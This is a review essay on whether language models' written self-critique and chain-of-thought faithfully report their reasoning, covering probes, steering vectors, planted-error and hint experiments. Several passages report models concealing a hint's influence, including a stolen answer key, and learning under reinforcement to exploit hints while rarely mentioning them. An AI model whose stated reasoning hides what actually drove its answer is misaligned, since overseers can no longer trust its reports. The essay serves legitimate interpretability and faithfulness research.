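This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that dialogue helps, such as Kim's finding that strengthening one conversational feature doubled a model's score on Countdown. The task explains part of the difference. A model playing Countdown can check a proposed solution exactly, so it is unlikely to discard a right answer, and Kim's model had many wrong answers to fix. The formula predicts the largest gains when accuracy is low, checking is easy and few right answers are lost. On mathematics benchmarks where a model already solves 80% or 90% of the problems, there are far fewer errors for the same habit to correct.

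Alternatively, training on texts full of self-criticism might improve a model's first answers, even if the criticism it later writes doesn't change them. The model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* was equally accurate with its critiques switched off, which fits this idea but doesn't test it.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They took long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that reached the right answer more than six times. They cut each solution at its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth, which gave six training sets with increasing amounts of reflection. Each set had the same total number of tokens, so the set with the most reflection covered about half as many problems as the set with the least. They then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

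More reflection in the training data produced better models. With Qwen3-8B's solutions, models trained on the sixth cut scored 4.05 points higher on average than models trained on the first, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. With DeepSeek-R1's solutions, better first answers added 2.65 points and later corrections added 1.15. The models wrote over 5,600 more tokens after their first answer, for very little benefit, but no more before it, so longer preparation doesn't explain the improvement.

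The content of the reflections seemed to matter less than their presence. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the share of training solutions in which a reflection corrected a wrong answer, from none to all. Neither accuracy nor the probability of correcting a wrong answer showed a clear trend. This result gives some reason to doubt the assumption behind Xi's self-talk data, that examples of successful correction would teach a model to correct itself. Yang's experiment taught a model to treat right and wrong answers differently, but that model was given a finished answer and learned only what to write next.

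The pattern is similar for reinforcement learning. Kang's team compared two open reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, before and after this training. First answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Kang's team suggests that reflections show a model several ways to solve the same problem. That would also fit Gandhi's successful training on solutions with wrong final answers. But a long solution that keeps returning to the right answer differs from a short one in many ways, and its benefit might have little to do with self-critique.

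Some evidence seems to point the other way. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own solutions with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed, it still solved 88% of the MATH test problems and used 488 tokens instead of 732. (The paper reports a 66% reduction, but the actual reduction is about 33%.) On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. So this model could do without many of the steps in its training text.

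The two results may be compatible. Nemotron could already reason at length, whereas Llama3.1-8B had solved only 7.9% of Kang's test problems before fine-tuning. Training on texts with a lot of reflection might help a model learn to reason but be unnecessary once it can. Also, most of the steps Zhao's team removed were calculations, so much of the useful reflection may have remained. Researchers could test whether self-criticism itself helps by replacing everything after the first answer in Kang's training texts with a second, independent solution of the same length. If first answers improved just as much, the benefit would come from seeing more solutions rather than from the self-criticism.

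## Error detection that the written critique leaves out

Written self-critique often leaves the answer unchanged, but models also sometimes reach a wrong answer in their reasoning, never criticise it, and then give the right final answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, call this hidden self-correction and take it as a sign that the model detects errors it doesn't mention. But a model could produce the same result without noticing any error, by working the problem out again while writing its answer.

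### A wrong conclusion followed by a right answer

The models in this experiment first write their reasoning between two markers, then give a final answer that usually includes a short worked solution. Phan's team had GPT-5 write the beginning of the reasoning for each question in GSM8K and MATH500. This opening sounds like someone thinking aloud, makes an arithmetic error at the first plausible calculation and stops. The tested model continues as if it had written the opening, finishes the reasoning and answers. A small grading model then checks the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer separately.

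In the paper's main example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the inserted text, she uses 3 + 4 = 6 eggs. R1-32B, a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, continues with 16 − 6 = 10 and 10 × $2 = $20, and ends its reasoning there. In the final answer, it works through the whole solution again, this time with 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and the correct result, 9 × $2 = $18. It doesn't mention that its reasoning had reached $20.

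The three distilled R1 models, which have 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, usually recovered silently, meaning they answered correctly without openly correcting the error. They did this in 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K and 41% to 59% on MATH500. They corrected the error openly in under 6% of GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B corrected itself openly much more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500. It recovered silently in 20.1% of GSM8K cases. For MATH500, the paper gives a silent recovery rate of 10.8% in the main text and 5.8% in an appendix.

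Without inserted errors, silent recovery occurred in at most 1.9% of responses. This figure makes the contrast with inserted errors look larger than it is, because most of the responses contained no wrong conclusion to recover from. R1-8B's reasoning on GSM8K reached a wrong conclusion 17.5% of the time, and the final answer was right in about one in nine of those cases. That recovery rate is still far below the model's 55% after an inserted error.

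Phan and colleagues infer that ordinary reasoning doesn't trigger the hidden ability. A simpler explanation is circularity, since a model often lacks the knowledge to fix its own errors. However, all of these models can add 3 and 4.

A model can also reach the right answer after flawed reasoning without detecting the error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 naturally occurring cases and found only two in which the argument for the answer failed. In one, the model had to say whether a violin mute raises or lowers a resonance frequency. It argued that the amplitude falls, which was the wrong quantity, but the frequency also falls, so its answer was correct.

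Silent recovery had been observed before. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed single numbers in the reasoning of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on school word problems. Sometimes the models pointed out the error, and sometimes they continued with the right number without mentioning it. Phan's experiment adds a case in which a completed line of reasoning reaches a wrong conclusion and the final answer contradicts it.

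### Remembering the answer or solving the problem again

GSM8K is a public benchmark, so the models might have memorised its answers. To test this, Phan's team had GPT-5 rewrite the problems with new numbers and settings. For example, the problem about Janet's eggs became one about Carlos's 30 oranges, of which he keeps 6 for his family, uses 8 for juice and sells the rest at $1 each. Silent recovery remained common, which is good evidence against memorised answers. The test can't show whether the models solve the problem again, since they can do that with new numbers too.

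Three further variants bear on that possibility. In one, the reasoning ended immediately after the inserted error. In another, the researchers hid the question while the model wrote its final answer, leaving it only the flawed reasoning. In the last, they made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The table shows how often each model recovered silently on GSM8K, in percent:

| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems | Reasoning stops at the error | Question hidden | "Based on my thinking above" |
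|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 48.7 | 80.5 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| R1-8B | 55.1 | 68.5 | 67.3 | 41.4 | 31.6 |
| R1-14B | 77.4 | 71.2 | 77.6 | 62.0 | 55.3 |
| R1-32B | 74.0 | 71.6 | 80.1 | 66.8 | 62.6 |

Phan and colleagues argue that recovery with the question hidden shows the model isn't bypassing its reasoning. But the reasoning restates most of the problem, so hiding the question doesn't prevent the model from solving it again. In their example, the reasoning still contains the 16 eggs, the 3 for breakfast, the 4 for muffins and the $2 price, and the final answer repeats the calculations 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × $2 = $18.

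The other two variants fit this explanation fairly well. In one, the reasoning stops at the error, so the model has no conclusion to copy and must work out most of the solution in its answer. All four models recover at least two thirds of the time in this variant, and on MATH500 the three R1 models recover almost exactly as often as when they complete the reasoning. The other variant tells the model to rely on its reasoning. This lowers recovery, from 55.1% to 31.6% for R1-8B, as expected if recovery comes from working independently of the reasoning.

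The model can get from $20 to $18 without any special mechanism. It tends to write out a full solution after its reasoning, and when it reaches "3 + 4 =", the most probable next number is 7, even though a 6 appears earlier in the text. The later steps then follow from the 7.

A separate experiment shows that the answer stage can detect errors in the reasoning. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to the end of a model's reasoning that named a different option as correct. They then either let the model explain its answer as usual or made it answer immediately. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. When the added conclusion had no justification, R1-32B followed it 17% of the time if it could explain its answer and 40% if it had to answer immediately.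 For R1-8B, the figures were 41% and 72%. For most of the six models tested, around 30% of answers changed depending on whether the model could explain first.

The same method would help settle the dispute about Janet's eggs. When it must answer immediately after its reasoning, the network should often answer $18 if it has already detected the error, but it should answer $20 if it finds the right number only by working through the problem again. None of Phan's variants includes this test.

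Still, "solving again" can't mean that the model disregards what it wrote earlier. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that distilled R1 models attend to their reasoning as they write the answer, and that small changes to activations in the reasoning can reverse the answer. In Yee and colleagues' study, all three models recovered more often when a number was too large by 101 than when it was too large by 1. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, most of that increase was in recoveries that never mentioned the error. The size of the error would make no difference to a model that ignored the earlier text. So some sensitivity to errors probably affects how much a model relies on its own text, even if the right number comes from a new calculation. Varying the size of the error in Phan's set-up would show whether this also holds for the final answers of reasoning models.

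### Looking for correctness in the activations

Researchers can also look for error detection inside the network. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. If h is the list of activations at some point in the text, the probe estimates

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Trained on many solutions labelled right or wrong, the probe learns which direction in the activations distinguishes them. Its quality is often given as an AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

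Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, applied this idea to the intermediate answers in long chains of thought. They split the reasoning at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", had a Gemini model mark each intermediate answer right or wrong, and trained probes on the activations at the end of each passage. Linear probes often worked about as well as probes with an extra layer. For an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probes' AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on MATH, but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.56 on those puzzles, barely above chance, so it had not learned a general signal of correctness.

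Within mathematics, though, the probe was useful. Zhang's team stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe gave an answer at least an 85% chance of being right. This used 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy on MATH from 88.6% to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers saved a similar share of tokens but reduced accuracy considerably more. The researchers conclude that the model encodes whether its answer is correct but doesn't fully use this information when deciding whether to continue.

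A probe can appear to recognise errors when it only recognises hard questions, because hard questions produce more wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in the reasoning, activations added little to predictions across questions once question difficulty was taken into account. They could still be used to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty alone can't explain.

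Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe on a 3B Qwen model to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. On held-out problems for four other models, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. The models' stated confidence differed little between correct solutions, where it averaged 4.87 out of 5, and wrong ones, where it averaged 4.55.

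Yuan's team then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. Subtracting the error direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most four points. Asking the model to revise its solutions lowered accuracy by three points, and asking it to revise only the ones known to be wrong raised accuracy by just one. Blending in activations from a correct solution at half strength made the 3B model's output incoherent, and its accuracy fell from 65% to zero. When the model wrote 12 solutions to each problem and the probe chose one, accuracy was 62%. A majority vote reached 75%, and at least one solution was right for 88% of the problems.

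They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can reveal errors but not correct them. The failure to choose among 12 solutions suggests that the probe may mostly measure difficulty, since all 12 answer the same question and such a probe would give them similar scores. On the one reasoning model they tested, wrong solutions did not score reliably higher than right ones to the same problem, though only 14 problems allowed the comparison. The probe may therefore have picked up less error awareness than its AUROC suggests. The patching result is also hard to interpret, since replacing activations so crudely could damage a model whatever those activations encode.

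More exact labels would help probes locate errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) samples many continuations from points along the reasoning to estimate whether a correct answer is still within reach. Training on those estimates rewards a probe for finding where the solution goes wrong, which training on a single label for the final answer doesn't do. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) decoded both the number a model was about to give and the correct one from its activations. A network that holds both numbers would have the information needed to detect a mismatch, but a probe can decode them even if the network never compares them.

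### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues went beyond reading the activations and tried to control error detection with them. For their training questions they paired two runs. In the ordinary run, both the reasoning and the answer were right. In the other, an inserted error had led the reasoning to a wrong conclusion, but the answer was still right. For each run they averaged the activations over the words of the final answer. The critique vector for a given layer is the average difference between the paired runs, over N questions:

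$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\big(h_{\text{inserted}}(q) - h_{\text{ordinary}}(q)\big)$$

*From Emergence to Control* had built a self-reflection vector in the same way, using activations at the words that begin a reflection.

They steered the model by multiplying the critique vector by a number α and adding the result to one layer's activations as the model wrote, much as Kim's team had done with a conversational feature. A positive α should make the model more critical, and a negative one less.

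To see what the vector might represent, the researchers converted it into word scores with the matrix the model uses to choose its next word. The top words included "wrongly" and "Nope" for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually" for R1-32B.

They then asked the steered models to find the first wrong step in other solutions, or to report that there was none. ProcessBench contains mathematics solutions, and BIG-Bench Mistake covers a wider range of reasoning tasks. The table gives the unsteered accuracy in percent and the change in points:

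| Model | ProcessBench, unsteered | α = −1 | α = +1 | BIG-Bench Mistake, unsteered | α = −1 | α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.7 | −4.2 | +2.5 | 54.3 | −3.8 | +3.6 |
| R1-8B | 40.5 | −1.5 | +2.5 | 25.6 | −5.1 | +7.3 |
| R1-14B | 72.1 | −1.6 | +1.8 | 53.4 | −1.7 | +1.3 |
| R1-32B | 75.7 | −2.7 | +2.2 | 54.9 | −2.8 | +2.3 |

The effects are modest but always go in the expected direction. On the ProcessBench solutions that contained an error, positive steering raised detection by about five points. One solution assumed that a man paid $30 a day for "an entire week" had worked five days. R1-32B accepted this as a standard working week without steering, but rejected it with steering because a week has seven days. For comparison, steering with the model's input representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. The researchers don't describe matching the two vectors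 in size, so weaker steering could explain part of that difference.

The vector had a much larger effect on recovery from inserted errors. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's accuracy after such an error rose from 77% to nearly 90% with positive steering, and fell to just over 50% with negative steering. Adding "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped reasoning also helped, and positive steering improved the results further.

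On ordinary benchmarks the benefit is much less clear. Positive steering raised accuracy in seven of Phan and colleagues' 16 comparisons, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two, although they describe the gains as consistent. The gains on AIME amount to one or two problems. Outside AIME, the largest gain was Qwen3-4B's on GSM8K, from 57.7% to 62.9%. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model without inserted errors answers 96% of GSM8K questions correctly, so something about the steering set-up had apparently already lowered its accuracy a great deal.

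It is unclear whether the vector represents error detection, because the paired runs also differ in other ways. One follows sound reasoning and the other follows reasoning that GPT-5 began and corrupted, and the answer contradicts the text before it only in the second run. *Reflection Steering* (2026) warns that averages of this kind can also pick up the prompt, the length of the text and general reasoning activity.

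Phan's team anticipated part of this objection. They had trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of run apart, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on GSM8K. They then applied it to runs where the model had not recovered and the inserted error had led to a wrong answer. If the probe detected only corrupted reasoning, it should label nearly all of these runs as recovered. It labeled 64% to 68% of them as recovered, compared with about 99% of the real recoveries.

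The probe classified 64% to 68% of failed cases with corrupted reasoning as "recovered", a mistake it almost never made on ordinary runs. The researchers find this reassuring because the rate is close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the corruption caused these mistakes, not guessing. The probe seems to respond partly to the corruption and partly to the recovery.

A second probe, trained only on corrupted runs, distinguished recovered from unrecovered runs with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. Using only corrupted runs removes the difference in style, but the content of the answers still differs. The activations come from the words of the final answer, where a recovered run has "3 + 4 = 7" and an unrecovered one may repeat "3 + 4 = 6", so a probe could tell them apart from the text alone. Evidence of hidden detection would have to come from activations recorded before the answer begins.

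The vector most likely captures something like contradiction of earlier text. That would explain why "but actually" is among its top words and why adding it makes a model more likely to object. Being able to control this is useful, but the vector doesn't show that R1-32B had noticed the error about the eggs before it wrote the 7.

### A verdict traced to attention heads

The clearest evidence of an internal check comes from a much narrower task. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3B Qwen model on Countdown with the R1-Zero recipe, which made its reasoning very regular. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model tries one combination after another, writing "(not 28)" after each failure and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20. The researchers therefore knew where each verdict would appear and could examine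 the activations just before it.

A linear probe at that point predicted the verdict with over 90% accuracy in most layers. Adding the probe's directions to the activations could reverse the verdict, so that the model labeled a failed attempt a success or a successful attempt a failure.

Lee and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that produce the signal. They examined attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 attended substantially to the target number in the prompt when a correct solution appeared. They ranked these 33 by how strongly their weights would activate later components associated with words like "success". Switching off three of them made the model reject its correct solutions almost every time and continue searching. Switching off three random heads had no such effect.

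This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because removing the comparison with the target removes the verdict. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a similar study of arithmetic, found attention heads that respond to whether the digits of a calculated result match those of the stated answer. Altering a few of these heads clearly improved error detection in four small models.

Both cases involve comparing two numbers already in the text. Most reasoning has no target to compare with, and Lee and colleagues say that checks based on general knowledge may work differently. Their results were also less clear-cut in a larger model. On the same task, they switched off 351 of the 1,920 heads in a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, choosing them in the same way. The model usually began by rejecting its correct solution, but then it often wrote something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works"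 and accepted it. The researchers take this as a sign of a larger verification circuit. In these cases, a written correction also succeeded after the model's first internal check had failed.

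## Testing whether the critique is faithful

Lee and colleagues could compare their model's written verdict with the computation behind it because the verdict always had the same form and the model always had a target number to check against. Ordinary self-talk is less regular. Researchers can test whether a remark like "398 is wrong, I dropped a carry" reports the evaluation the model acted on by deleting the remark, reversing its verdict, planting an error at a known location, or comparing the verdict with a probe's reading of the activations. No single test is conclusive, and most of the evidence so far concerns reasoning in general rather than critiques that developers trained a model to write.

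### Four tests

Deleting a critique shows whether the model needed it. Suppose a model has 398 for 17 × 24, writes a remark about the carry, and corrects the answer to 408. If it makes the same correction with the remark removed, it didn't need the remark. The remark could still be faithful, because the model may have reported an evaluation that it would have acted on anyway. If the model keeps 398 without the remark, the remark mattered, but perhaps only as a prompt to try again.

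A fair deletion test gives the model an equal second attempt without the critique. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) uses a similar control when the critic and the reviser are separate models, comparing revisions made after a tiny critic's comments with revisions made without comments. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that adding a critique stage raised a 1.5B model's MATH500 score from 55.6% to 58.0%, which is 12 more problems solved.

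Researchers have also run deletion tests on trained self-critique. Switching off the critiques in *Stepwise Think-Critique* left accuracy unchanged. In *Agentic Critical Training*, closing the reasoning block before the model could write anything lowered its score on choosing between actions by about six points. Both models kept most of their performance without the critiques, though this doesn't show that the critiques were unfaithful.

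Reversing the verdict tests whether the model's next move depends on what the critique concludes. The researcher changes "408 is right" to "408 is wrong" and lets the model continue. If it submits 408 anyway, it isn't acting on the written verdict. If it recalculates, it is responding to the verdict but may still be ignoring the reason. SPOC, for example, was built so that the model writes a new solution after every negative verdict, so a reversed verdict would probably trigger one whatever the stated reason. To test the reason, the researcher can keep the verdict and change only the reason. If the model fixes a carrying error even when the edited critique places the error in a different step, the stated reason wasn't guiding the fix.

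*Agentic Critical Training* comes closest to testing a reversed verdict on a trained critic. It inserted an argument for the wrong action, and the model then chose that action far more often. The insertion changed the verdict and the reason together. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) documents another problem with such experiments. A 3B model often followed a wrong answer line at the end of a solution, even though its own correct steps were just above it. A reversed verdict may therefore change the answer simply because it comes last.

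Lee's team reversed verdicts by changing activations, which avoids this problem. Their model resembles one trained to critique itself, but its training rewarded only answers and format, not checks. Switching off the same kind of attention heads also disabled checking in the base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a check that already existed.

When researchers plant an error in a model's reasoning, they know both what verdict a critique should reach and what reason it should give. If they change 17 × 4 = 68 to 17 × 4 = 58, a critique that rejects the total should point to that step. A critique that blames 17 × 20 instead might just be mistaken. But if the model blames 17 × 20 and then corrects the 58, its behavior contradicts its stated reason, which is much stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. If the model corrects the error without comment, as Phan and colleagues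 often observed, something other than a written critique led to the correction.

The remaining test compares the verdict with a probe's prediction. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence when the probe is applied just before the verdict, because it may only be detecting the word that the model is about to write. Applying the probe earlier helps to avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues could predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. A tenth of the way through a passage, their probe's accuracy was 14 points below its peak of 79%.

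Zhang's team compared the probe's reading with the correct answer, not with the model's own verdict. The informative cases for testing faithfulness are those where the written verdict is false. If the probe's reading matches the false verdict, the model has probably made an honest mistake. If the probe indicates the truth while the model writes the opposite, the critique has left out information that the probe detected. A researcher would still have to change the activations to show that the model uses this information.

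### RFEval and the planted argument

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, February 2026), the largest planted-error study discussed here, covers reasoning in general. It tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in mathematics, code, logic, tables, reading, law and the review of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, so that the model continued as if it had written the argument itself.

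Their definition of faithfulness needs two outputs, the normal one o and the one after the insertion, o′. Call the answer that a piece of text supports its stance. An output is consistent, χ = 1, if its reasoning, explanation and answer all share one stance, or if any change of stance comes with an explicit account of what was wrong before. The inserted argument has influence, κ = 1, if it changes the stance of the model's reasoning or of its answer. Then

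$$RF(o,o') = \mathbb{1}\big[\chi(o)=1 \,\wedge\, \chi(o')=1 \,\wedge\, \kappa(o,o')=1\big]$$

The researchers count only cases in which the inserted argument opposes the stance the model takes on its own.

The definition has an odd consequence for self-critique. In this invented example, the model normally reasons to 408 and gives that answer, while the inserted argument reaches 398 by miscalculating 17 × 4 as 58.

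| What the model does next | Consistent | Influenced | Faithful under RFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to 398 and answers 398 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons to 398 and answers 408 without comment | No | Yes | No |
| Switches to 408 without comment and answers 408 | No | No | No |
| Points out that 17 × 4 is 68 and answers 408 | Yes | No | No |

The last row describes what a developer would want from self-talk, but it fails the test because the inserted argument changes nothing in the end. So a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's written reasoning leaves out its real reasons. A model that follows whatever appears in its own reasoning scores well. Han and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that faithful models will often be "faithfully wrong".

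Overall, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful. The share of faithful cases ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B across models, and from 24.2% in code to 70.2% in law across subjects. Open corrections don't seem to account for most of the failures. The most common failure was inconsistency after the insertion, as in the second and third rows. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often dropped the inserted stance as soon as they began writing their own text. Qwen models and distilled R1 models more often kept it through the reasoning and dropped it in the explanation or answer, as R1-32B did with Janet's eggs.

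Han's team also compared versions of two models that differ only in their later training. These are the shares of faithful cases, in percent:

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | – |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the score by 14 points in one model family and 10 in the other. This is worrying, but reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model lowered MiMo's score by almost nothing, so the reward alone doesn't explain the drop. Some of the drop may also come from models getting better at resisting bad arguments, which lowers the score whether or not they do it openly.

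Accuracy predicted faithfulness poorly. After adjustment for model and task, the correlation between the two was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). A modest link is possible, but a model's benchmark scores are not good evidence that its reasoning is faithful.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also plant a hint in the prompt. The hint may change the model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, either because the model conceals the hint's influence or because it doesn't detect it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers in a prompt could sway models whose reasoning never mentioned them. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short and corrupted the reasoning of Claude models, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks.

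In March 2026, Young applied the hint method to 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. The hints included a reference to a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation, and a claim that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to the suggested option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

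The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size. But they depend heavily on who does the judging. Young also used a pipeline that accepted any response containing certain keywords and sent the rest to three other language models. The table shows acknowledgment rates in percent for the five hints that add text to the prompt:

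| Hint | Influenced cases | Judged by Claude | Judged by the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Answer expected by the grader | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The 43-point gap for the professor's opinion probably comes from responses that mention the professor but present the answer as the model's own conclusion. A keyword search accepts these, but Claude may not. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the pipeline and seventh with Claude, so I wouldn't rely much on any ranking.

 

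The lowest rate may also be partly an artefact. Only 11% of the runs with the "earlier answer" hint produced a switch, compared with 54% for the stolen answer key. Some switches are bound to happen by chance, so faithful reasoning would not mention the hint, and these make up a larger share of the total when the hint rarely influences the answer.

The influenced models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers, according to keyword counts. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

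Young found a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the 39% that Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, and the two studies used different judging criteria. To test self-critique in the same way, researchers could attach the hint to one step of a solution and check whether the model's critique of that step mentions it.

### Why a correct verdict isn't enough

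Suppose two critics check whether 17 × 24 is 408. The first works out the multiplication in its critique and compares the results. The second recognizes 408 from its training data and judges it correct, then writes out the same multiplication because critiques usually contain one. The two critiques are identical, but only the first describes how the critic reached its verdict.

A reward for correct verdicts can't distinguish them. If z is the true label of a solution y to question x, and v is the critic's verdict, the expected reward is

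$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(v = z \mid x, y)$$

The reward doesn't depend on the critic's stated reason, so two critics that give the same verdicts with the same frequency earn the same reward, whether the reason produced the verdict or the verdict came first. Training can therefore make the verdicts very accurate without favoring either kind of critic.

More elaborate rewards also fail to ensure that a critique is faithful. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critique for how much it improves the revised response, which favors effective critiques. The meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2* checks that the flaws a critic reports exist, which favors correct reasons. The second critic's multiplication would pass both checks. Training a critic to imitate existing critiques doesn't help either when those critiques come from a model that could already see the answer.

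In a position paper on self-consistency, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to how developers train language models. Standard objectives score each output separately, but the accuracy of a self-description depends on the model's behavior on other inputs. They propose rewards that score several outputs together. They concede that ordinary training may produce consistent behavior at sufficient scale, so their argument shows only that a verdict reward doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

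Some evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. According to Young, Yanda Chen's team found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Han and colleagues took a reward for reasoning steps from an open training codebase and computed it on outputs from distilled R1 models. It averaged 0.63 for consistent outputs and 0.67 for inconsistent ones, so training on it would not reward consistency.

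### When the model needs the text

A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If judging a solution takes a long calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them in later text. So a critique that the model needs in order to continue must contain real information.

Critiques can carry information that a reviser uses. *CriticGen* (2026) trains a model to write a score, a reason, a suggestion and a revised answer. Leaving the reasons out of the training data lowered the rate of successful revisions from 73.5% to 60.5%, while the other measures changed little.

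If the reply is right, the written reasoning should matter most on tasks that a model can't solve without writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easier questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall, with hard science questions from GPQA Diamond. They trained probes to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at each point in the reasoning. Another language model read the same text and judged whether it had indicated an answer yet.

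On MMLU, the probe could often identify the final answer almost from the start, long before the reader could tell it from the text. On GPQA, the probe and the reader started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between their rates of improvement over the course of the reasoning, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, which fits the reply very well. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so the reader lagged behind the probe even on hard questions.

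Whether a model needs its written reasoning also depends on its ability. On MMLU, the probe for a 1.5B distilled model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, whereas the probe for the full 671B model was accurate early on. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect this trend to continue, with explanations causing answers less often as models do more reasoning in a single pass through the network. They argue that an explanation should not have to cause the answer to count as faithful. But people will also give stronger models harder problems, some of which may still require written reasoning.

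Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. This counts against the view that such remarks are just a habit of style. But the results were inconsistent on whether the remark and the shift happened at the same time. A hard question could cause both, in which case "wait, that's wrong" would indicate general uncertainty rather than a particular change of mind.

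*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested adding a verification pass to finished reasoning, with 40 questions per benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0% to 40% on GPQA but fell from 87.5% to 65.0% on a logic benchmark where it had committed to its answers early. This fits the idea that checks help when a model is still undecided. But guessing on GPQA's four-option questions should score about 25%, so a starting score of 0% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. The extra pass may have fixed that.

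Much self-critique comes after a model has its answer, and over 90% of the reflections in Kang's study did not change that answer. The answer depends least on these critiques, so it gives the least assurance that they are faithful. Useful steps may be rare even before that point. Zhao and colleagues found that only 6.4% of the steps in a 7B distilled model's reasoning on AIME problems had a True-Thinking Score above 0.3.

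The reply also doesn't show that the critique is faithful. If the text is necessary, it must contain something the model can use, but it doesn't have to give the true cause of the verdict.

### Training models to report honestly

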